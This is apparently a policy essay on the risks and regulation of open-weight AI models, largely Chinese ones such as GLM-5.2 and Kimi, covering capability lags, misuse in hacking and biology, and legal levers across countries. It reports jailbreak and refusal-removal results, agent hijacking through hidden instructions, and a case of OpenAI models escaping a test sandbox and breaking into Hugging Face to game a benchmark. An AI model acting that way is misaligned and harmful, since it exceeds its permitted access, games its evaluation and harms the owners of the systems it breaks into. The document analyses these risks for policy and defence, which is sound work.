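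Neither model completed the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same as both open-weight and closed models improved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed models in 2027.

### Lags outside hacking

Estimates of the lag based on general measures range from three to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026 on its index of overall ability. Epoch AI put the May gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla also reported a lag of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier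 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). On a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

It is also unclear whether open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in general. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking. Epoch AI's figures show the reverse, a lag of four months overall and six to seven in hacking, though they cover different models and dates. The choice of tests shifts the estimated lag by several months, so small changes from one report to the next are weak evidence that the gap has changed.

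People without a data centre wait longer for frontier-level performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card reach frontier performance within a year of the frontier models' release.

### What a lag means for defenders

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model gives attackers the same ability with no one monitoring their use.

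Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched it on narrow tasks in June, 4.3 months (about 130 days) later. If a software company started on release day, spent 30 days searching its product for vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, and took another 60 days to write and test fixes, its customers would have 40 days to install them before GLM-5.2 caught up. A hospital that updates its systems twice a year could easily miss that deadline. On long attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so defenders had more than two extra months to prepare for those attacks.

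In February nobody could have known that the deadline would fall in June, but AISI's range of four to seven months at least allows a forecast. Counted from the April jump, that range runs from August to November, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November. Anthropic had expected many other companies to build models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK.

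Defenders need access to the closed model to make use of this time. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Everyone else had to wait for the participants' fixes.

A published security fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. For such flaws, defenders have only the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed, however far open-weight models trail the frontier. Attackers also adapt faster than defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught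 the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

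## Which harms cross borders, and how much does publication add to them?

An open-weight model published in one country can hurt people in another in three ways. An attacker can misuse it, an organisation can build on it and inherit its flaws, or a copy can cause harm without anyone instructing it to. Some of this harm would happen anyway, through closed models or older tools, so publication adds only the rest.

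### Misuse by an attacker

Suppose a criminal group downloads a model that a Beijing company published and uses it to break into a hospital's computer systems in another country. Before publication, the company could have withheld the weights, and the Chinese government could have told it to. After publication, neither can do much to stop the group. Police where the group lives can act if they know about it, and if the group rents the model from a hosting company, that company can cut it off. The hospital can keep its systems up to date, but neither it nor its government had any say in the release.

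The developer's main remaining protection is having trained the model to refuse harmful requests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without extra filters. It gave the model 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't mention a crime, so an attacker may only need to leave out the motive to get the model's help.

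The Next Web reports that in SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

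Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added more protection to GLM-5.3, including filters for risky requests and monitoring of the model's work. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic still got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the difference between the models' results is large.

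All these tests measure what an attacker can get by wording a request cleverly. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Refusal rates are therefore better evidence about casual users than about skilled attackers.

### Weaknesses that organisations inherit

A company that builds on a foreign model can be harmed even if no one misuses the model itself. Many companies now run models as agents, which can read email, open documents and run code. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a calendar invitation, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. The agent might then send customers' data to the attacker.

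CAISI tests whether models can be hijacked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one kind of malicious task.

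Political censorship can also spread across borders with a model's weights. In November 2025 CAISI measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with in its answers. The share was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very small in Spanish and Arabic. A school in Singapore that tested a homework assistant built on this model only in English could easily miss a slant that its pupils would meet in Chinese. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but it asked OpenAI's GPT-5 the same questions.

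The developer could prevent these weaknesses by training the model differently. The organisation that adopts the model can also choose another model, test this one in the languages its users speak, fine-tune it, or limit what the agent can reach. Its customers usually have none of these options.

Publishing a model's weights adds less to the harm from its flaws than to the harm from deliberate misuse. A closed service from the same developer could have the same flaws, and its customers would also have to send their data abroad. But free weights encourage more organisations to adopt the model, so the same flaw can turn up in many products.

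### Models that cause harm on their own

A model may also pursue a task in a way its operator never intended, for example by breaking into another computer or copying itself there. In simplified tests of self-replication, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to the British institute AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. At that point, AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to.

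*Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, without being asked to, escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them score better on a hacking benchmark. Publication played no part, because the models were closed. OpenAI could pause parts of its testing and add safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model with the same tendency could not pause copies held by others.

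The victims would be the owners of the computers the model reached, who might be in a country with no link to the developer or the operator. The developer could reduce the risk by testing for such behaviour before release, and anyone who modifies the model could test it again. After that, prevention depends mostly on the operator. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face quoted in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. The July breach shows that even a leading developer can get that isolation wrong.

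### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the harm that publishing weights adds to what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to assess it. Their authors include employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models, but critics of open release can use the method too. It has six steps:

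1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, security updates or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using the same models.
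6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not shown that open models increased the risks, though the risks could still be large. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

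The answer depends heavily on what the model is compared with in the fourth step. A model may add a lot compared with a web search, much less compared with a closed model, and almost nothing compared with an open-weight model released a month earlier.

#### A hacking case

Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers finding software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free tools such as Metasploit. Defenders could use the same tools on their own software, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find vulnerabilities.

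That was in early 2024. The same steps can be applied to GLM-5.2 in June 2026, with a moderately skilled criminal group that wants to use software flaws to break into systems. The group already had the older tools, and it could also have tried a closed model with about the same hacking ability, which had been on sale for four months. The existing defences include security updates and the closed provider's filters and account bans.

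GLM-5.2 gives this group roughly the same ability without a provider watching. This matters most to criminals whom a provider would ban and who can't build such tools themselves, and less to an intelligence agency with its own hackers.

Closed models are an imperfect baseline, because people get past their safeguards too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked across many kinds of request. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. If closed models become much harder to misuse, publishing an equally capable open-weight model adds more risk relative to them.

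Providers can also find it hard to tell an attack from legitimate security work, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

Defenders can also run GLM-5.2, and they have access to their own code and activity logs. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. For now, this is true of organisations that closed developers admit to their restricted programmes, but less so of everyone else. It's unclear how many criminal groups have the skill and hardware to run a model this size, but Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate from 2024 no longer seems right for a group like this one.

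#### A biological case

The threat here is a person without scientific training who wants to produce a dangerous virus. Much of the relevant information was already on the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to it.

Later evidence points the other way. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for people with frontier models as for people with only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). The chance of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 10 in 100 people had succeeded with the internet alone, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 34 in 100.

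AISI's result shows how much AI adds to what the internet already offers. Measuring what publishing weights adds would require a different comparison, between an open-weight model and an equally capable closed one with its safeguards switched on. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answers more sensitive biology questions than American models, which suggests a difference between open and closed models, but the finding doesn't show whether the extra answers would help a novice.

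Someone with written instructions for making a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the strongest defences may lie at those later stages. AI already helps with the practical work to some extent. In AISI's tests, models did up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, though they still struggled to design plasmids (small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

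Publication therefore probably adds some biological risk, but the size of that increase is much less certain than in hacking. The possible damage is also far greater, since a contagious disease would not stay in the country where the attack took place. A small increase in the probability of a biological attack could matter more than a large increase in ordinary cybercrime.

#### What the test leaves out

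Small increases can add up, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they published gpt-oss. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% easier than the release before, the attack ends up about 2.6 times as easy as it was at the start, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would avoid this problem, but people would have to agree on the date.

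The test also covers one threat at a time. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single task. Private AI agents could help with many tasks, so a model that adds little to each might still change how criminal groups operate.

An assessment made on release day can also go out of date as people modify the model. Tse and colleagues propose setting out in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation could warn defenders, but the weights would already be public.

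Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their test covers only known kinds of threat and doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of publishing a model or the harm of withholding one. Nor does the test specify which society's risk should be assessed. A Chinese developer might judge a release safe for China, where it earns money and can talk to regulators, while most of the victims would be in other countries.

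### How much misuse is on record?

The clearest documented harm involves image generators rather than language models. By early 2024 people had used open models to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Kapoor and colleagues, who cite several incidents with demonstrated harm. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But open models let non-experts make images of a particular person, and many run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk beyond existing tools, and that stopping the spread of the models was generally no longer feasible.

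There is much less evidence of hacking with open-weight language models. ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that jailbreaks for GLM-5.2 circulated on Russian-language hacker forums within days of its release. This shows interest in misusing the model, but it doesn't show that anyone used it in a successful attack. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two of the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking, an extortion scheme and an espionage campaign. Both involved its closed Claude models.

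Anthropic could report those cases because the attackers had used its service. An attacker running a private copy of a model leaves the developer no such record, and the victim may see the break-in without learning which model the attacker used. The small number of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that open-weight models do little harm, though it doesn't suggest that they do much. The AISI and CAISI findings on biology come from tests, not attacks.

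### The case for openness

Private hosting is the most practical benefit. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a company abroad. AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base because no provider can change or retire them once they are in use. For the same reason, a developer can't take a model back from a criminal.

Researchers benefit too, because they need the weights to study how a model works internally and a fixed copy to repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do if a company retires the model. Some of AISI's own safety research requires access to weights. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. For some studies, such as tracing where a model's biases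 came from, researchers also need the training data, which most developers withhold.

Open weights also affect who has power over AI. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will and won't do for its users. Open weights let a ministry or a small company make some of those decisions itself, and they let more firms compete to build products. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this competition extends to the market for AI chips, which remains highly concentrated. Countries that build on Chinese weights still depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

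#### How Hugging Face investigated the OpenAI breach

The breach that showed what a closed model could do by itself is also the best-known example of an open-weight model helping defenders. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began with a malicious dataset. Two flaws in the site's dataset-processing software let the attacker run code on one of its machines. From there the attacker collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

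The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. To find out what had happened, its security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. The team first tried leading closed models through commercial services, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

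The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

At that point Hugging Face still didn't know who was responsible, or whether the attacker was using an open or a closed model. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own agent had broken out of a test that OpenAI had considered highly isolated (*OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

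EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation after the security team had contained the intrusion. Some headlines went further and credited the model with stopping the attack. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other organisations to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

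The case is good evidence that blunt filters can hurt defenders, and that a private model is useful when the data is sensitive. It's weaker evidence that the most capable models should be open, because closed providers could give verified security teams access with fewer restrictions. That wouldn't solve the privacy problem, though. Hugging Face's business also depends on sharing models, and it has more engineers and computing power than most victims of an attack.

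Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, claims more broadly that systems which stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web, and says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities because attackers adapt much faster.

### Would restricting American models help?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the United States can prevent the spread of capable models by restricting its own developers. Once such models are freely available elsewhere, he told Hall, malicious users can get comparable abilities without American models. He also objects to letting a few companies control the most powerful systems.

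Events in June gave this argument some support. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Restrictions may also push customers towards models with weaker safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) reported fears that American limits on security work would drive customers to Chinese competitors.

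But GLM-5.2 was not a full substitute for the models America was restricting. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, it scored little more than a third as high as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Restricting the strongest models kept some abilities from becoming widely available, though only for months.

The case for restricting them anyway is that, even if the restriction eventually fails, those months give defenders the preparation time AISI describes. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objected to such restricted access when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams also need advanced defensive tools.

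Stoica's argument is strongest against restrictions by one country alone, because it assumes that someone else will soon publish a comparable model. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights by only two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Chinese developers could lengthen the delay for everyone, which American restrictions alone cannot do.

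## What can one country's law do about weights published in another?

Laws can regulate a model at six points: the developer, the export of the weights, the website that hosts them, the cloud company that runs them, the business that builds on them, and the person who misuses them. Only the developer's own government can reliably stop a release. Other governments have most of their power at the later points, over companies and people on their own territory.

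### The developer

The United States puts pressure on Chinese developers mainly by restricting what they can buy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its November report with the House's China committee, notes that Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply a listed firm with controlled technology. But the list doesn't stop anyone from downloading the weights a listed firm publishes, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 while on it.

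Sanctions of the kind Treasury Secretary Bessent raised against Moonshot could go further and forbid Americans to do business with a company. This could cut off licence fees from American hosts, but most people who download K3 pay nothing. American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked a ban on the video app TikTok in 2020, and a court might apply it to weights too.

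### The European Union's rules for open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, posting weights on a public download site counts as offering the model.

The Act normally requires developers to provide technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

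A developer can't claim the exemption for a model with a restrictive licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, that includes any licence that makes some users negotiate a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large companies that sell access to models, so Moonshot probably can't claim the exemption for K3. DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT licence, which would qualify.

A developer also loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

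The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A common way to estimate that number is to multiply the parameters used for each token by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. An efficient developer can therefore build a strong model without triggering the presumption, although the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

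For the most capable models, a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. As Özcan and colleagues note, the code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and instead emphasizes safeguards before release and clear documentation.

A developer with no European office has to appoint a representative in the EU, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption. If it ignores the rules, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. That is a large fine for a start-up, but the Commission would struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in Europe.

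*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission can also order a developer to take a model off the market. Such an order would hurt a company that sells services to Europeans, but it would not delete the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare, *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually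 Have?*).

### The export

Countries normally use export controls on technology leaving their own territory. Beijing could use them on Chinese models, and the House report mentions accounts that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. The most ambitious attempt to control weights was the United States' Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025.

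Under the framework, a company needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any other country if the model was trained with at least 10^26 calculations. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the Commerce Department would presume approval for a list of allied countries and refusal for everyone else. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the rule also covered the weights of models trained in foreign data centres that used controlled American chips, including later fine-tuned or compressed versions.

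But the framework did not control published weights, because American export law doesn't cover information that is already public. The only exception was for closed models built by giving an open model a large amount of further training. Courts and officials had fought over similar questions in the 1990s, when the government tried to control encryption software.

Under the rule, an American developer would have needed a licence to send its best closed weights to a Polish company, because Poland was not on the list of allies, and the department would normally have refused. Yet it could have posted the same weights online for the whole world without a licence, and so could a Chinese developer using American chips. The rule protected companies' secrets from theft and transfer and was never meant to stop companies from publishing them.

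The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, gave exporters 120 days to comply (BIS 2025). In May 2025, two days before that deadline, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so nobody learned how well it would have worked.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, is an American company, so American authorities have the most direct power over it. The EU also has some power through its Digital Services Act, under which a hosting site that learns of illegal content must act on it or risk liability. The site doesn't have to search every upload, though, and weights are rarely illegal in themselves, so there is usually nothing to report. The Commission's AI guidelines also place a model provider's duties on whoever uploads the model, not on the site.

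Governments can make particular models illegal. In February 2025 Britain announced a new offence of possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. That approach suits a model with one obvious criminal purpose, but such a law is much harder to write for a general model that can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders.

Removing a Chinese model from Hugging Face worldwide would mostly make it less convenient to find, because people could still get it elsewhere. Chinese developers also use ModelScope, a site run by Alibaba, and anyone with a copy can share it privately.

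For the largest models, cloud companies are a better target for regulation, since few users own enough chips to run these models themselves. A government can require cloud companies on its territory to check customers, filter requests and keep records. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department set security-testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. It also proposes that the department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release.

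American cloud rules would reach further than most because Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres around the world. A smaller country could regulate cloud providers on its own soil, but its residents could rent servers abroad. Cloud rules also wouldn't cover models that run on a home computer.

### Businesses that adopt the model

A government has the most control over companies in its own country that build on foreign models. The two House committees began investigating such companies in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)). Their chairs compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment. The House intelligence committee warned about it in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

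The chairs argue that models will be harder to remove than radio equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. In spring 2026 Anysphere released the model Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi (Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*).

The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A phone network depends on its supplier for parts and updates, while a company can run downloaded weights for years without contacting the developer. The chairs have a stronger case about the future, because a company that builds its products around Chinese models will want the next version, and Moonshot has already begun asking large hosts for money.

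The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using Chinese models for federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Most private companies could keep using the Chinese models.

#### Would a wider ban work?

Supporters of a ban want to act before companies become dependent on Chinese models. They also worry about flaws that customers can't see. CNAS reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions, although CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. A ban would also give American developers a protected market. The House report argues that they can't match Chinese prices while state funds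 and subsidised computing help cover Chinese developers' losses.

One argument against banning weights published abroad is that companies such as Airbnb would obey the ban, but ransomware gangs, which already break the law, would not. A ban would also take useful tools from security teams, such as the one at Hugging Face that used GLM-5.2 to investigate the company's July breach.

A ban would be hard to enforce too. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States or updating existing copies there. The ban made existing copies less useful because antivirus software needs frequent updates, but model weights keep working without updates. An inspector would also have to recognise a model that had been modified and renamed inside a company's private systems.

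A general ban would therefore do little to prevent misuse. It could reduce the harm from hidden flaws, but a ban limited to government work and critical infrastructure would provide much of that benefit and be far less burdensome.

Some Americans have proposed restricting the publication of American weights instead. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that this would push the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build their own. The argument seems right about adoption, but it doesn't address the risk of misuse if an American developer is about to publish a more dangerous model than any Chinese one already available.

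#### Labels and safe harbours

An origin label would tell customers what they are using. The House chairs want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. In June 2026 the G7 countries and the EU published voluntary guidance on what such a list should contain, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). A mandatory list would have forced Anysphere to name Kimi from the start. It would help a hospital choose software, but it wouldn't protect the hospital from criminals, who would not disclose the models they use.

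Other proposals aim to give companies an American alternative. In September a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for American labs that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the labs want protection from it so that they can work together against security threats and distillation.

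The schedule matters because companies can't plan around occasional releases. But the proposal would also increase the number of capable models that people can misuse, so its safety depends almost entirely on how strict the evaluations are. The proposal would not change Chinese releases.

### The person who misuses it

Criminal law can reach anyone the police can identify and arrest. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that attackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, exposing the data of at least 68,000 people. Investigators found 33 internet addresses used in the attacks.

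The American security company CrowdStrike traced the activity to a server in Hong Kong. It found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese open-source hacking tool, mainly with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's coding program Claude Code (The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026)). In one session, the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old who had studied at a university in Guangdong. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money, but nobody has confirmed a name, and the CV could be false.

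The House chairs call the case an early warning about open-weight models. It is stronger evidence than the forum posts about jailbreaks, because banks actually lost data. How much publishing the weights contributed depends on where the attacker ran the model. DeepSeek would have records that Chinese police could demand if the attacker used the company's own service, but not if the attacker ran a private copy.

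South Korea can prosecute an attack on its banks wherever the attacker was. But if the suspect is a Chinese citizen in Guangdong, an arrest depends on the Chinese government, and Chinese law forbids extraditing citizens, though China can try them itself. South Korea can strengthen its own defences without China's cooperation. Its financial regulators are considering looser rules on separating banks' networks from the internet so that banks can use AI to protect themselves, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

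### Britain and Malaysia

Britain has one of the world's best government AI testers, AISI, but little law specific to open-weight models. AISI examined Kimi K3 through Moonshot's service and published a warning four days before the weights came out, but it had no power to delay the release. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues expected a British AI bill that year, but the government didn't introduce one. The older Computer Misuse Act does cover attacks from abroad on computers in Britain.

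Malaysia has fewer means to respond. It was not a founding member of the international network of government AI testers set up in 2024, and its short-lived "sovereign" system ran on DeepSeek. It can set conditions for what its ministries buy. Its Computer Crimes Act, like Britain's Computer Misuse Act, covers attacks from abroad on computers in the country. To judge a new model, it can read what the British and American government testers, AISI and CAISI, publish.

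Those reports cover the questions that the British and American governments care about. CAISI's propaganda test of Kimi K2 Thinking produced very different results in Chinese and English, so a Malaysian ministry can't assume that either result holds in Malay. The ministry could run a similar test itself fairly cheaply, since it would need only a set of questions and people who speak the language. Testing for advanced hacking ability takes much more expertise.

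### Can a licence do the work of a law?

A licence sets terms of use that travel with the weights across borders, and those terms vary widely. The MIT licence lets people do almost anything if they keep the copyright notice, and the Apache licence adds rules on patents and on marking changes. "Responsible AI" licences also forbid uses such as discrimination and disinformation, usually in about 13 provisions, according to CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy.

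CEPA's article also describes differences in Chinese licences. DeepSeek V3's licence left out a common restriction on using AI in policing, justice and asylum decisions. A Tencent licence forbade uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards" of other countries. According to the article, this clause could enable Chinese political censorship, since Chinese courts would hear any dispute. Companies therefore have reason to read the licence carefully, but the article gives no example of a developer enforcing the clause this way.

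The main weakness of a licence is enforcement. Usually only the developer can sue over a breach, because others, such as a hospital attacked using the model, are not parties to the licence. The developer also has to find out about the breach first. Even if it cancels someone's licence, that person can still run the model. Most countries also haven't settled whether copyright protects weights, because a training algorithm sets the numbers rather than a person. Without copyright, a developer would have little claim against someone who got the files from a third party and never accepted the terms.

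Licences work best against large, visible companies with something to lose, so Moonshot can use one to seek a share of Microsoft's revenue, while Meta's ban on military use apparently didn't stop Chinese military researchers. CEPA's article suggests moving disputes to a neutral place such as Singapore or London, which would make the terms fairer to foreign businesses but no easier to enforce against criminals.

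### One attack, four countries

Suppose someone removes the refusals from GLM-5.3 and posts the altered version online. A man in Brazil rents servers from a small company in Singapore, runs the model there and uses it to break into the computers of a clinic in Germany.

German police can open a case immediately because the damage happened in Germany. They need the Singaporean company's records to find the attacker, and a formal request between governments can take months. Singapore can order the company to hand over its records and close the account, but there may be little to hand over if the company kept no logs. The attacker can also rent from another company the next day.

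Brazil can arrest him. Its constitution forbids extraditing people born Brazilian, so he would probably face trial there, with evidence from Germany and Singapore.

The EU can ask Z.ai how it tested GLM-5.3 for hacking risks, and fine the company if it broke the rules. The person who removed the model's refusals probably has no duties as a model provider under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only if the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The House report puts the cost of removing safeguards at a few thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of what that much computing power would cost.

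American authorities could press Hugging Face to remove the altered version if it was posted there. China could have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, and can still influence what the company does with its next model. Germany had no say in the release, but it could have required the clinic to install security updates and keep offline backups.

If the attacker had used his own machine instead of renting one, the case would not have involved Singapore or the only company that might have noticed the attack while it was happening.

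## How do Chinese developers and regulators decide which weights to publish?

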